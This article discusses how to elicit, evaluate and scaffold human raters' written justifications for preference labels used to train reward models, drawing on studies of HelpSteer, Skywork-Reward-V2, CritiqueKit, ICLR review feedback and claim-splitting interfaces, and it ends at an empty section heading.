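Raters can increasingly use language models to tidy their writing, which can change a justification's score without changing its reasons. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 measures of peer-review quality that use a language model as the judge. It compared 674 human reviews with 4,044 rewrites that changed the wording but kept the judgments and arguments. In a check of 50 pairs, people said the two versions would give an author equivalent feedback in 94% of their answers.

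The rewriting significantly changed the scores on 23 of the 29 measures. Some changes were too small to matter much in practice, such as 0.012 points on a five-point scale of relevance, but one overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, and comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 points out of 5. A project can't fix this by subtracting a constant, because scores fell on all five measures that compared each review with a human-written reference.

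The other six measures stayed stable. Three counted a review's insights or how many were actionable, and three checked whether it contained particular kinds of content, such as criticism or discussion of the results. This is a reason to ask a model the five narrow questions rather than how good a justification is. The two judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, gave the same verdict on 24 of the 29 measures. Rewriting may affect newer models' scores less, but a project can test its own judge model by having a model rewrite a hundred justifications and scoring both versions.

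Training on human scores also helps. The Kuaishou researchers found that a very small language model differed from experts by 0.66 points on specificity, its worst result among the six qualities they scored. Training it on expert scores cut the difference to 0.37. Using a separate trained evaluator for each quality reduced it to 0.28, still almost twice the difference between experts. For most projects, it is practical to have people code a few hundred justifications, then calculate kappa both between the people and between their codes and the model's. The model can take over the questions where it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

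### Testing for faithfulness

None of these measures can detect an unfaithful justification. B gets five yeses whether or not the boiling point decided the rater's choice.

The choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* shows that it is hard to tell from a justification's text whether the rater chose the response it defends. After participants picked a response, the next page sometimes showed the other one as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they then wrote were indistinguishable from their ordinary ones in length and writing time. One participant had picked a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". That justification names a passage and gives a reason for liking it.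 The page showed only one response, so swaps would probably be easier to notice on a form that shows both.

Specific justifications can at least be tested for faithfulness. Of the 200 justifications for swapped responses, 21% drew on the response the participant had rejected, 34.5% drew on the one they had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. "Good response. I like it" fits any choice, so no one can test whether it is faithful.

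A detailed reason also doesn't require access to the person's thinking. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a person's demographic profile and their choice between two responses, and had it explain the choice using five psychological and cultural theories. They describe the results as plausible explanations, not as truths about the person's inner state.

Tests of faithfulness therefore have to compare what raters write with what they do. They can look for influences that nobody mentions. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a classic experiment in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position. HelpSteer2-Preference shows a much weaker pattern, with Response 2 winning 41.6% of the time and Response 1 winning 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that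 stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favor whatever they read last. Randomizing the order would distinguish these explanations. If position still affected the choices, the justifications would be leaving out part of the cause.

The same comparison works for style. Wang and colleagues found that only 5.9% of the Nemotron justifications discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and they take this as a sign that their instructions kept raters focused on substance. But those instructions also give raters a reason not to mention style, even if it influenced their choice. A better test would be to count how often raters prefer the friendlier or longer of two equally correct responses.

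A project can also test a justification by editing the feature it names. For example, it could correct the boiling point in Response 2, change nothing else, and show the new pair to other raters. If Response 1 wins far less often than before, the error mattered to raters as a group. To learn whether it mattered to one rater, the project would have to show that rater the edited pair some weeks later. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters change their scores even when the responses stay the same, so the test also needs unedited pairs for comparison.

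## Writing guidance that tells raters what a good reason contains

Raters can meet the standard set by the five yes-or-no questions only if they know about it. They learn it from the guidance, the written instructions on what to value in a response and how to write about it. NVIDIA has published the guidance for two of its datasets. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave raters what they call "minimal guidance" on writing justifications. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the following year, they prescribed the length, style and opening words.

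| Choice | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priority | Instruction following, correctness, formatting, clarity | Overall helpfulness, correctness and completeness, clarity, length, complexity of language |
| "Slightly better" | No difference in instruction following or correctness | Helpfulness scores at most 1 point apart on a five-point scale |
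| "Much better" | Only one response is correct, or only one follows the instructions | Helpfulness scores at least 2 points apart |
| Ties | Prefer the shorter response | Prefer the shorter response |
| Checking facts | Search the internet when unsure | Search allowed, AI tools banned |
| Length of justification | No limit | 10 to 50 words |
| Wording | Use the labels "@Response 1" and "@Response 2" | The same labels, a fixed opening and complete sentences, with no vague statements, first person, lists or links |

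### Which quality comes first

Raters need criteria ranked by priority because one response is rarely better in every way. Without a ranking, a rater who values accuracy and a rater who values clear layout can choose different responses and both write good justifications.

Ranking the criteria in a strict order can produce bad choices, though. Suppose the prompt about cooking pasta in the mountains had also asked for an answer in three sentences. Response 1 is correct but has only one sentence, while Response 2 has three but gets the boiling point wrong. The 2024 guidance puts instruction following above correctness, so a rater who applied it literally would choose Response 2. The definition of "much better" doesn't resolve this, because only Response 1 is correct and only Response 2 follows every instruction.

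The 2025 guidance handles such cases better by telling raters to judge the overall effect of a response's errors rather than count them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, even though it has more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. This rule also helps with justifications, since a rater who has to weigh the effect of an error has already worked out why it matters.

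Putting overall helpfulness at the top of the list is less useful. The 2025 guidance defines it as a summary of all the other qualities, so ranking it first doesn't help a rater decide which of them should take priority when they conflict. The ranking also makes "Response 1 is more helpful" look like the most important reason a rater could give. A project can keep an overall score and still tell raters not to use it as a reason.

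Priorities can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request for a research report. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, stylistic ones have a weight of 1 or 2, and common errors carry a penalty. Each criterion must make sense to a non-expert without further context, which is a good test for any line of guidance. Writing criteria for each prompt allows a recipe and a legal question to be judged by different priorities, but someone has to check the criteria, as Jin and colleagues did with theirs.

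### What "slightly better" means, and what to do about ties

Tying preference strength to the gap between scores lets a program catch contradictions. If a rater scores two responses 4 and 3 for helpfulness and then calls the preferred one "much better", the form can prompt the rater to reconsider. The ranges for the labels overlap, so raters can call a one-point gap either "slightly better" or "better".

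The rule mostly formalized what raters already did. In HelpSteer2-Preference, preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. When the scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so equal scores don't prove a tie.

Written definitions don't guarantee that raters will use the scale in the same way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, overall preferences on general, science and coding prompts clustered around a clear "better" for one response or the other, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the raters for the first set of prompts, may have trained them to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Scale AI can't be the whole explanation, because it also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference,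 where preferences clustered around zero too.

Neither document lets raters call two acceptable responses equal. Wang and colleagues wanted raters to commit to a preference and look harder for differences. The rule for ties is to prefer the shorter response, which produces a label quickly. A project that uses this rule should have raters who apply it write "I found no difference, so I followed the tie rule" as their justification. Otherwise they may invent a reason, and the reward model may learn to prefer brevity from pairs where raters didn't care about length.

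The 2025 guidance is also inconsistent about how binding the rule is. In the list of priorities, a preference based on length is "acceptable" when everything else is equal, but under preference strength, raters "should" choose the shorter response. Small contradictions like this are easy to miss in a document several pages long, and different raters will follow different versions.

### Length limits

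The 2025 guidance requires every justification to start with a statement such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which a program can easily find, remove or move to the end. This solved a problem Wang and colleagues had with HelpSteer2-Preference, where they needed a program to find the verdict in each justification but raters had put it in different places. The verdict appeared only in the first sentence in 57.6% of justifications, in both the first and the last in 27.5%, and only in the last in 7.3%. The rest had no clear verdict.

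However, that statement uses seven or eight words, so a rater can reach the ten-word minimum by adding "It is clearer." A minimum should apply only to the words after the verdict, and even then it can't make a reason specific.

The 50-word maximum leaves room for one good reason. Justification B, the best of the five pasta examples, has 34 words, or 42 with the fixed opening, so a second reason of similar length wouldn't fit. The limit is sensible if the project wants only the main reason for each choice, but it's too tight when one response is more accurate and the other is safer, because the rater needs to explain the trade-off.

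HelpSteer3 raters also wrote a separate reason for each response's helpfulness score. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used these longer texts to train one model to criticize responses and another to revise them. Each reason had to be 50 to 250 words, open with a sentence such as "The response is mostly helpful", and avoid mentioning the other response. Raters could see both responses before finalizing their comments, which discouraged them from being too harsh about small faults.

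The two limits seem to have affected raters differently. The separate reasons averaged 438 characters and the justifications for preferences 215, or about 88 and 43 words by HelpSteer2-Preference's rough conversion of 500 characters to 100 words. Raters therefore stayed near the bottom of the longer range and close to the top of the shorter one. Raising the maximum for preferences might let some raters write more, but raising it for the separate reasons would probably change little.

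A project that trains only on comparisons may not need the separate reasons. They raise the minimum writing for each pair from 10 words to 110 across the three texts. They also don't explain the choice, since a reader can have accurate descriptions of both responses and still not know which difference decided it.

### Rules for wording

The ban on vague statements is the wording rule most relevant to quality, but the 2025 guidance doesn't define "vague". A rater could reasonably think "more accurate and better organized" is specific, because it names two qualities. To be usable, the rule needs a test that raters can apply to their own sentences.

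Banning the first person removes padding such as "I think that" and makes the text more suitable for training a model that will write impersonally, but it also makes some honest reasons harder to express. "I laughed at the last line" is a faithful reason for preferring a joke, while "The last line is funnier" presents the rater's taste as a fact about the joke. "I couldn't confirm the date" is similarly useful to a reviewer. A project can ban empty phrases and still let raters describe their reactions and doubts. If it needs impersonal training text, it can rewrite a copy later and keep the original.

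Raters also had to leave out links to any sources they used to check facts. This keeps web addresses out of the training text, but a reviewer who wants to check a claim has to repeat the search. A separate field for links would solve this without affecting the justification.

### What changed between the two datasets

Under the 2025 guidance, the average length of a justification fell from 483 characters to 215. In the HelpSteer3-Preference comparison, the share containing a word related to correctness fell from 67.7% to 49.4%. The earlier paper evidently counted the same words differently, so its 12.9% can't be compared with the 49.4%.

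Shorter texts have less room for any given word, so some decline was inevitable. If correctness words appeared at random and at a steady rate, the drop in average length would raise the share of justifications without one from 0.323 to 0.323^(215/483), or 0.605, leaving about 40% with one. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other qualities.

| Words related to | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference | Expected from shortening alone |
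|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% | 40% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% | 39% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% | 24% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% | 8% |

By this estimate, raters used their limited space to write about correctness and coherence more often than before, and about general helpfulness slightly less often. This is what a ban on vague statements should achieve. But the estimate is crude, because words don't appear at random, and HelpSteer3 raters had already discussed helpfulness in the separate reasons.

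The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the guidance, because the projects differed in many other ways. The newer dataset has specialist raters for science, coding and languages other than English, and a second company, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters. Its prompts came partly from a different collection of chatbot conversations. The text before each response was longer, averaging 2,638 characters instead of 711, and the responses came from a different mix of models.

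Looking only at the general prompts removes some of these differences. Justifications for those prompts averaged 228 characters, and 49.4% contained a correctness word, the same share as in the whole dataset. But the prompts and responses still differed, and the length limit was introduced at the same time as the wording rules. The limit is the most likely reason for the shorter text, and Wang and colleagues also give this explanation. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether the ban on vague statements made any justification more specific, or whether the shorter justifications were better.

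### Whether guidance improves the ratings themselves

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on how guidance affects labels. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. They then had people check existing preference pairs under three levels of support, and trained the model further on the results.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
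|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Preference attributes and guidelines for the pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the attributes and guidelines. For each pair of responses, they identified the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want from a good response, and how to decide between the two. People who checked 500 of these descriptions rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

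The full protocol added rules for different types of task. It also required raters to check factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. Raters could consult AI systems on other matters too, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

The same raters worked under all three conditions, with different pairs in each so that they couldn't rely on memory. Before the test, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of pairs and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Unaided checking gained only 0.4 points, which may just reflect differences between the sets. Adding the attributes and guidelines brought another 0.7 points, barely more than the 0.6-point difference. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which differences between the sets are unlikely to explain. There is therefore much stronger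 evidence for combining written guidance with proper checking than for using the guidance by itself, where the evidence is weak.

Search and AI tools probably help most when a question has a factual answer. In a separate test, people working without AI tools matched the project's reference labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Combining people with language models raised agreement to 87% and 77%. The reference labels came from a similar mix of human and AI work, which favors the combination, but this doesn't explain why the improvement was so much larger on objective pairs.

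These results all concern the quality of labels. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether raters with better guidance wrote more specific or faithful reasons. Checking facts would plausibly help, since a rater who has looked up the boiling point of water at altitude can explain the mistake in Response 2 and is less likely to get the science backwards, as one of the five pasta raters did. But a rater could also look up the answer, correct the label and write only "Response 1 is more accurate", without explaining the mistake.

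Liu and colleagues also favored objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where the rater couldn't decide, so their results provide little evidence about pairs of stories or jokes. They estimate that each checked pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, and raters spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. A project could therefore reasonably require searches only when a factual claim might decide the winner.

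HelpSteer3 banned AI tools, while Skywork encouraged them. For justifications, the best policy is probably to let raters use AI to check facts but not to write their reasons. Since a model's arguments can sway raters, they should record an initial choice before using the tool, then ask it narrow questions such as "Does water boil at a lower temperature at high altitude?" rather than which response is better.

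### What strict guidance costs

Detailed guidance can make everyone write the same way. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 language datasets in which paid workers had written questions or other test items. On average, the most common wording pattern in a dataset's instruction examples also appeared in about 60% of the items workers wrote. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the instruction examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, as did 59% of the workers' questions. In the two datasets where the comparison was possible, the pattern was much less common when workers had seen no examples.

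This matters if a model will learn from the text. Across seven of the datasets, models trained only on items with the common pattern scored 55.9 on test items that had it and 42.2 on those that didn't. The gap was smaller for larger models. The effect on justifications could be different, because these workers were writing questions and copying examples, while raters would be writing reasons and following rules. A fixed verdict sentence is probably harmless, because a program can remove it. Uniform wording in the rest of the justification is more worrying, and a project can check for it by listing the most common phrases every week.

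Raters may also copy their reasons from the instructions. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of coding responses were told to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an accepted style. Their justifications mentioned verbosity in 38.0% of cases, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and Wang and colleagues think the extra instructions probably caused the difference. If the instructions made raters notice missing comments that would trouble a programmer, they worked as intended. But a rater might also choose the code that looks more familiar and then write about comments because the instructions mention them, and that justification would be unfaithful. A sudden rise in one reason after the instructions change is a warning sign of this, especially if raters keep choosing the same winners as before.

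The third cost is that guidance may keep minority preferences out of the dataset, which makes the loss harder to see. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines for each pair made raters more consistent but may have missed such preferences. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, shows how this can happen. Legal annotators write a rubric for each question. For questions without a checkable answer, a language model scores the responses against the rubric to produce a preference, and a person then reviews the pair against the same rubric. The project keeps only the pairs where the person agrees with the automatic preference.

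This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but in a training dataset it would hide mistakes in the rubric. A lawyer might notice that the lower-scoring response spotted a filing deadline the rubric had left out, but the pair would just be dropped because of the disagreement. Projects with strict guidance should let raters mark a reason as "not covered by the guidance", keep those cases, and have someone read them regularly. If several raters cited the same missing consideration, that would be a good reason to change the guidance.

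### Rewriting a vague instruction

Instructions often describe a good justification without telling the rater how to produce one. The 2025 guidance tells raters to "avoid vague statements/lack of specificity". A more usable version would be:

> Name the difference that most influenced your choice. Quote a few words that show it, or say what is missing and from which response. Then explain how that difference would help or harm the person who asked. If your sentence could describe hundreds of other pairs, make it more specific. If you prefer one response but can't say why, write "No clear reason" instead of inventing one.

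Raters can check their own reasons against this guidance. "Response 1 is more accurate and helpful" could describe hundreds of pairs, so the rater has to go back and find the inaccuracy. Quoting "raises the boiling point" provides the evidence, and the rater then has to explain that the reader would learn the wrong cause. Asking what decided the choice, instead of what is wrong with the rejected response, makes it clear that raters are being asked for their real reason, though they can still give a different one.

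The option to write "No clear reason" is mainly for stories, jokes and other matters of taste. Some raters will use it to avoid work, so the project should track how often each rater chooses it and on what kind of prompt. Frequent use on factual questions would be suspicious.

The project should test the new wording before it replaces the old one. It can randomly assign raters to either version, give both groups the same pairs and word limit, and have coders score the justifications without knowing which instruction each rater saw. Using the same word limit avoids the main problem with comparing the two HelpSteer datasets. The coders should also count how often each group writes about the same few faults, because an instruction that produces more specific reasons could still narrow what raters look for.

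## Checklists and prompts shown while the rater writes

Raters usually read the guidance before they start and may have forgotten much of it by the fiftieth pair. A project can remind them with a scaffold, which is any support shown during the task, such as a checklist, a question beside the text box or an automatic comment on a draft. The most detailed experiments on scaffolds studied comments written by students and academic reviewers rather than paid raters.

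### How CritiqueKit works

CritiqueKit checks a comment on someone's design while the reviewer is still typing. Ngoon, Fraser and colleagues, in *Interactive Guidance Techniques for Improving Creative Feedback*, describe how the final version works:

1. The reviewer types a comment into a text box.
2. A panel shows three boxes, labeled "Is Specific", "Is Actionable" and "Is Justified". The program ticks each box when it detects that quality in the text.
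3. A list of ready-made expert comments changes to show examples of whatever is missing. If the reviewer has named a problem without giving a reason, the list shows comments that give reasons.
4. The Submit button turns from red to yellow to green as the boxes fill up. Reviewers can submit on yellow, and they can tick or untick a box themselves if they think the program is wrong.

The program classifies comments by crude rules. It counts a comment as specific if it has at least five words, as actionable if it contains a phrase such as "maybe try" or "you should", and as justified if it contains "because" or "so that". Its labels matched those of human coders 67% of the time for actionable comments and 75% of the time for justified ones. It counted "user flow is simple" as actionable because "user" contains "use".

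It would tick "justified" for pasta justification A, which is empty, but not for B, the best of the five. So any benefit from the boxes is more likely to come from reminding people what to include than from measuring it accurately. One participant said that he didn't trust the boxes, but that they made him reread his comment.

### Suggestions that stayed the same

Ngoon and colleagues first tried the suggestions without the boxes. Eight teaching assistants in an undergraduate design course could draw on a list of 526 comments by earlier assistants while they graded seven assignments. Four of them reused comments from the list, on 75 of 583 student designs. The assistants said they mostly reworded ideas from the list. Seeing positive comments there reminded one assistant to praise as well as criticize.

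Next, 29 design students used boxes and suggestions together for five weeks to comment on their classmates' work. Only 15 of them ever interacted with the boxes. The students wrote 898 comments but reused suggestions on only 27 designs, and most of those suggestions were vague, such as "I wish this was more visually appealing". The order of the suggestion list may have encouraged vague choices. The students' own comments were added to the list, which put the most-used comments first, then the shortest, so a short remark that fits any design would rise to the top.

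A randomized experiment with the same version also found no benefit. Forty design students reviewed three restaurant websites online, half with CritiqueKit and half with a plain text box. They wrote 323 comments, and the two groups' comments did not differ significantly in length or in their mix of praise, problems and solutions. Most of the students with CritiqueKit paid some attention to the boxes, since 65% corrected at least one. But only 15 of their 155 comments included a suggestion from the list, and 8 of the 11 suggestions they chose were vague. The most popular was "great use of color".

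### Suggestions that adapted

For the second experiment, Ngoon and colleagues made CritiqueKit's suggestions depend on what the comment was missing. They gave the tool to 24 students and a plain text box to 23 others. Both groups first heard a short explanation of good feedback, so the experiment measured what the tool added to basic guidance.

Coders who didn't know which group had written a comment found all three qualities in 53% of the CritiqueKit comments and 30% of the others. In one comment with all three, a student asked for a section of the page to be smaller because it wasn't the main focus. The CritiqueKit comments averaged 44 words and the others 39, not a significant difference, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

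Participants rated the suggestions 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the boxes 3.67. Nearly all the participants were new to design, and many said the suggestions helped them put their thoughts into words. That is useful when someone already has a thought to express, but a preference rater who only knows that one response feels better might adopt a well-worded reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

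### How well the result holds up

Coders counted more specific ideas per comment in the CritiqueKit group than in the comparison group (5.2 compared with 3.9), and more ideas that were specific, actionable and justified at once (2.2 compared with 1.0). The groups did not differ significantly in the number of actionable ideas or in the number of justified ideas, meaning those that gave a reason.

These results can all be true. The students may have given about as many reasons as before but attached them more often to a specific suggestion, or the increase in reasons may have been too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Better specificity can't easily explain the whole gain. The coders judged 98% of the CritiqueKit comments specific, compared with 83% of the others. If nothing else had changed, and specificity were unrelated to the other two qualities, the share of comments with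 all three would have risen from 30% to only about 35%.

Ngoon and colleagues do not report the share of comments that were both specific and justified, which would be the most useful figure for preference rating. Their combined measure also requires an actionable suggestion, which raters don't usually need to give.

The statistical test also overstates the evidence. Ngoon and colleagues compared the two percentages with a chi-square test, which assumes that every comment is independent. But 47 people wrote the 158 comments, and someone who gives a reason in one comment will probably give one in the next. A standard correction divides the result by the design effect, which depends on the average number of comments per person, m, and the correlation between comments by the same person, ρ:

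design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

1. Each person wrote an average of 158 / 47 = 3.36 comments.
2. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2.36 × 0.3 = 1.71. The 158 comments then carry about as much information as 92 independent ones.
3. The chi-square falls from 8.33 to 8.33 / 1.71 = 4.88, and the p-value rises from about 0.004 to 0.027. (The published p-value is 0.01.)

The result therefore remains barely significant at the 5% level, where the chi-square threshold is 3.84. It would lose significance at a correlation of about 0.5. The correction should also be larger if some people wrote many more comments than others. For example, if the standard deviation of the number of comments were 60% of the average, the chi-square would be about 4.0. With the simpler correction, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gain is roughly 3 to 43 points.

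A larger problem is that the two experiments differed in much more than whether the suggestions adapted. Ngoon and colleagues later had the first experiment's comments coded for the same three qualities, so the two can be compared.

| | Fixed suggestions | Adaptive suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 design students, online | 47 students from a psychology and cognitive science pool, in person, 44 of them with no design course |
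| Work reviewed | Restaurant websites | Paper prototypes of mobile apps |
| Boxes | Positive, specific, identifies a problem, presents a solution | Specific, actionable, justified |
| Source of suggestions | Crowd workers' comments on a weather app | 47 expert comments written to apply widely |
| All three qualities, plain text box | 35% | 30% |
| All three qualities, CritiqueKit | 26% | 53% |

Such different results are unlikely to be due to chance, even with the same correction for repeated comments. But the table shows several differences besides adaptation that could explain them. The earlier version had no box for reasons, so it never reminded anyone to give one. Its suggestions came from a different task and were often poor. Beginners may also have had more to gain than design students. An experiment to isolate the effect of adaptive suggestions would need to give similar people the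 same boxes and expert comments, and vary only whether the list changed.

A project that can build only part of the system should probably start with the boxes, because they take little work to build and don't suggest reasons to raters. For preference rating, the "actionable" box could become "compares both responses".

### AI feedback on a draft

Language models can now check a whole comment rather than just search it for the word "because". Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They randomly chose about half of the 44,831 peer reviews to receive feedback. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Further calls to the model merged their suggestions, removed petty or inaccurate ones and formatted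 the rest. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting and could ignore it.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that never received any, usually because the system found nothing to criticize. Even if none of those reviews changed, at least 22.4% of the selected group were updated, so the feedback raised the update rate by at least 13 points. This is stronger evidence than the CritiqueKit result, although it shows only that reviewers edited their text.

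Evidence that the edits improved the reviews is more limited. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues took these examples from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and followed more than 60% of them. Across all the reviews, reviewers followed only about 18% of suggestions, so the 89% doesn't measure the average benefit of offering them. Length may also have influenced the preference, because reviewers who updated their reviews added an average of 80 words, and people tend to score longer reviews higher even when the extra text is padding.

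In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to detecting or segmenting objects, and the reviewer pasted the question into the review word for word. The question made the review more useful to the paper's authors, and its source matters little to them. In preference rating, however, a rater could paste in a reason that is specific and justified but not faithful to why they preferred the response.

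The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes or on acceptance. A similar result would be good in a preference project, since a tool meant to improve the writing shouldn't change the ratings. But averages can hide changes in opposite directions, so the project should also count how many individual ratings change after feedback.

Each review cost about 50 cents and took about a minute to process. This would be expensive for a preference pair, since the Skywork team could check a whole pair for less. Justifications are much shorter than peer reviews, so processing them should cost less, but raters would need the feedback within seconds, before they moved on to the next pair.

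Pointing out problems in a text may produce most of the improvement, even without advice on how to fix them. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds weak passages in peer reviews, such as "X is not clear" with no explanation, and writes advice for repairing them. Two PhD students rewrote 50 reviews using only the list of problems, while two others also had the advice. The number of problems fell by 85.2% with the list alone and by 92.4% with both.

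The advice may have helped with the reasons in particular. Senior students who compared the two sets of rewrites found the ones made with advice better justified in 90% of cases. But each group had only two people, so the difference could reflect their writing ability rather than the advice.

The students also followed 96% of the advice, far more than the reviewers at ICLR. The students had agreed to rewrite reviews for a study, while the ICLR reviewers had already submitted theirs and had little reason to revise them. A preference project is likely to get more revisions if it shows raters the feedback before they submit. The four students apparently hadn't written the original reviews, so the exercise tested whether people can make a criticism clearer, not whether the revision reflects the critic's own view.

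### Rubrics and fault boxes

CritiqueKit's boxes describe the comment, while a rubric lists criteria for judging the work and helps reviewers decide what to comment on. In *Almost an Expert*, Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016) tested whether a rubric could make up for a lack of expertise. They hired 12 people with a design degree and professional experience, and 24 they classed as novices, to critique weather dashboards by 15 design students. Half wrote in an open text box, and the rest had to choose a design principle from the course instructors' list before adding their own comments.

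The students rated every critique from 1 to 10 for helpfulness without knowing who had written it. They rated the experts' critiques as more helpful than the novices' without the rubric, but the difference was not significant with it. The rubric also made critiques more specific and more positive, both of which the students liked.

The rubric did less to improve the reasons raters gave. Yuan and colleagues compared experts working without the rubric to novices working with it, and found that highly rated expert critiques more often gave clear reasons for their points. The novices' reasons tended to be shallow and only loosely connected to the problem they had raised. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that a list of criteria can help a rater find something to say without helping them explain why it matters. A rater with "factual accuracy" on a list may look for an error and find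 the claim about the boiling point, but they still have to know some physics or look it up to explain the mistake.

HelpSteer3's form had 12 boxes for faults in each response. Five concerned correctness: incorrect information, missing key information, missed requirements, unwarranted refusals and outdated content. The other seven concerned clarity and included repetition, contradictions, awkward phrasing and failing to address a false premise in the prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test whether these boxes improved the justifications.

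A ticked box is also too vague to be a justification. "Contains incorrect information" is true of the second pasta answer, but it doesn't identify the false sentence. The form could solve this by asking for details as soon as the rater ticks the box. The rater would highlight any incorrect or contradictory words, or type in the missing information.

A project also should not add up the ticks to get a score. HelpSteer3 raters had to tick "outdated" whenever a response needed more recent information, but they were not supposed to lower the score if the response had stated its own cutoff date. According to the guidance, one serious error can also outweigh several small ones.

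Criteria written for a particular prompt make it easier for raters to give specific reasons. In *LegalRewardBench*, one question asks what an agency should do if a company doesn't pay a fine. Under its rubric, a good answer should mention a written demand, a surcharge of 3% of the fine per day up to the amount of the fine, and an application to a court within three months. The winning response gave the rate and the limit, while the losing one left the rate vague. A rater with this rubric can easily cite that difference to justify the choice.

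Such rubrics take a lot of work. Five law students spent 560 hours checking the pairs, or about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs the project kept, after other legal annotators had written the rubrics. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time. The project had no comparison group without rubrics, so this figure doesn't show how much the rubrics helped. Krause, Garncarz and colleagues also point out in *Critique style guide* that rubrics need experts to write them and may not carry over from one area of design to another.

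Having a model write the rubric is cheaper but less dependable. *LegalRewardBench* tested five language models as judges, with and without having them write their own rubrics first. Writing rubrics changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for four models and lowered it from 80.7% to 71.8% for the fifth, Kimi-K2.5. The researchers suspect that the models' rubrics were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness. Human raters might use a model's rubric differently, but a criterion as general as completeness would not help them notice a missing court deadline.

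### Breaking responses into claims

Raters may also write vague justifications because they have lost track of two long responses. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface uses paler text for claims less relevant to the prompt and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. The full responses remain visible.

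For the pasta answers, the interface might connect "water boils below 100 °C" in Response 1 with "thin air raises the boiling point of water" in Response 2 and label the link "boiling point". A rater would then see the contradiction without having to remember one answer while reading the other.

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people through Prolific to compare five pairs of responses with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Leaving out people who were completely certain of their answers increased the gain to 6.4 points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with the claims.

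The test compared each person's results under the two interfaces, so it avoids the problem with repeated comments in CritiqueKit. But it used only ten pairs of responses, all chosen to need no specialist knowledge, and the gain might differ for other prompts. "Accuracy" here means agreement with earlier raters, who could have been wrong.

It is less clear which part of the interface helped. In a follow-up, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each version was used for 108 comparisons, so people got one fewer right without the links and about four fewer without the shading.

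Shi and colleagues did not ask for justifications, but claims would probably help raters name a specific feature, because they could click on a claim and then explain why it matters. Claims could also narrow raters' attention. One participant warned that people might analyze the pieces without forming an impression of the whole text, and Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. A project should therefore leave the interface out for stories and jokes, and let raters turn it off for short answers like the ones about pasta.

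### How checklists fail

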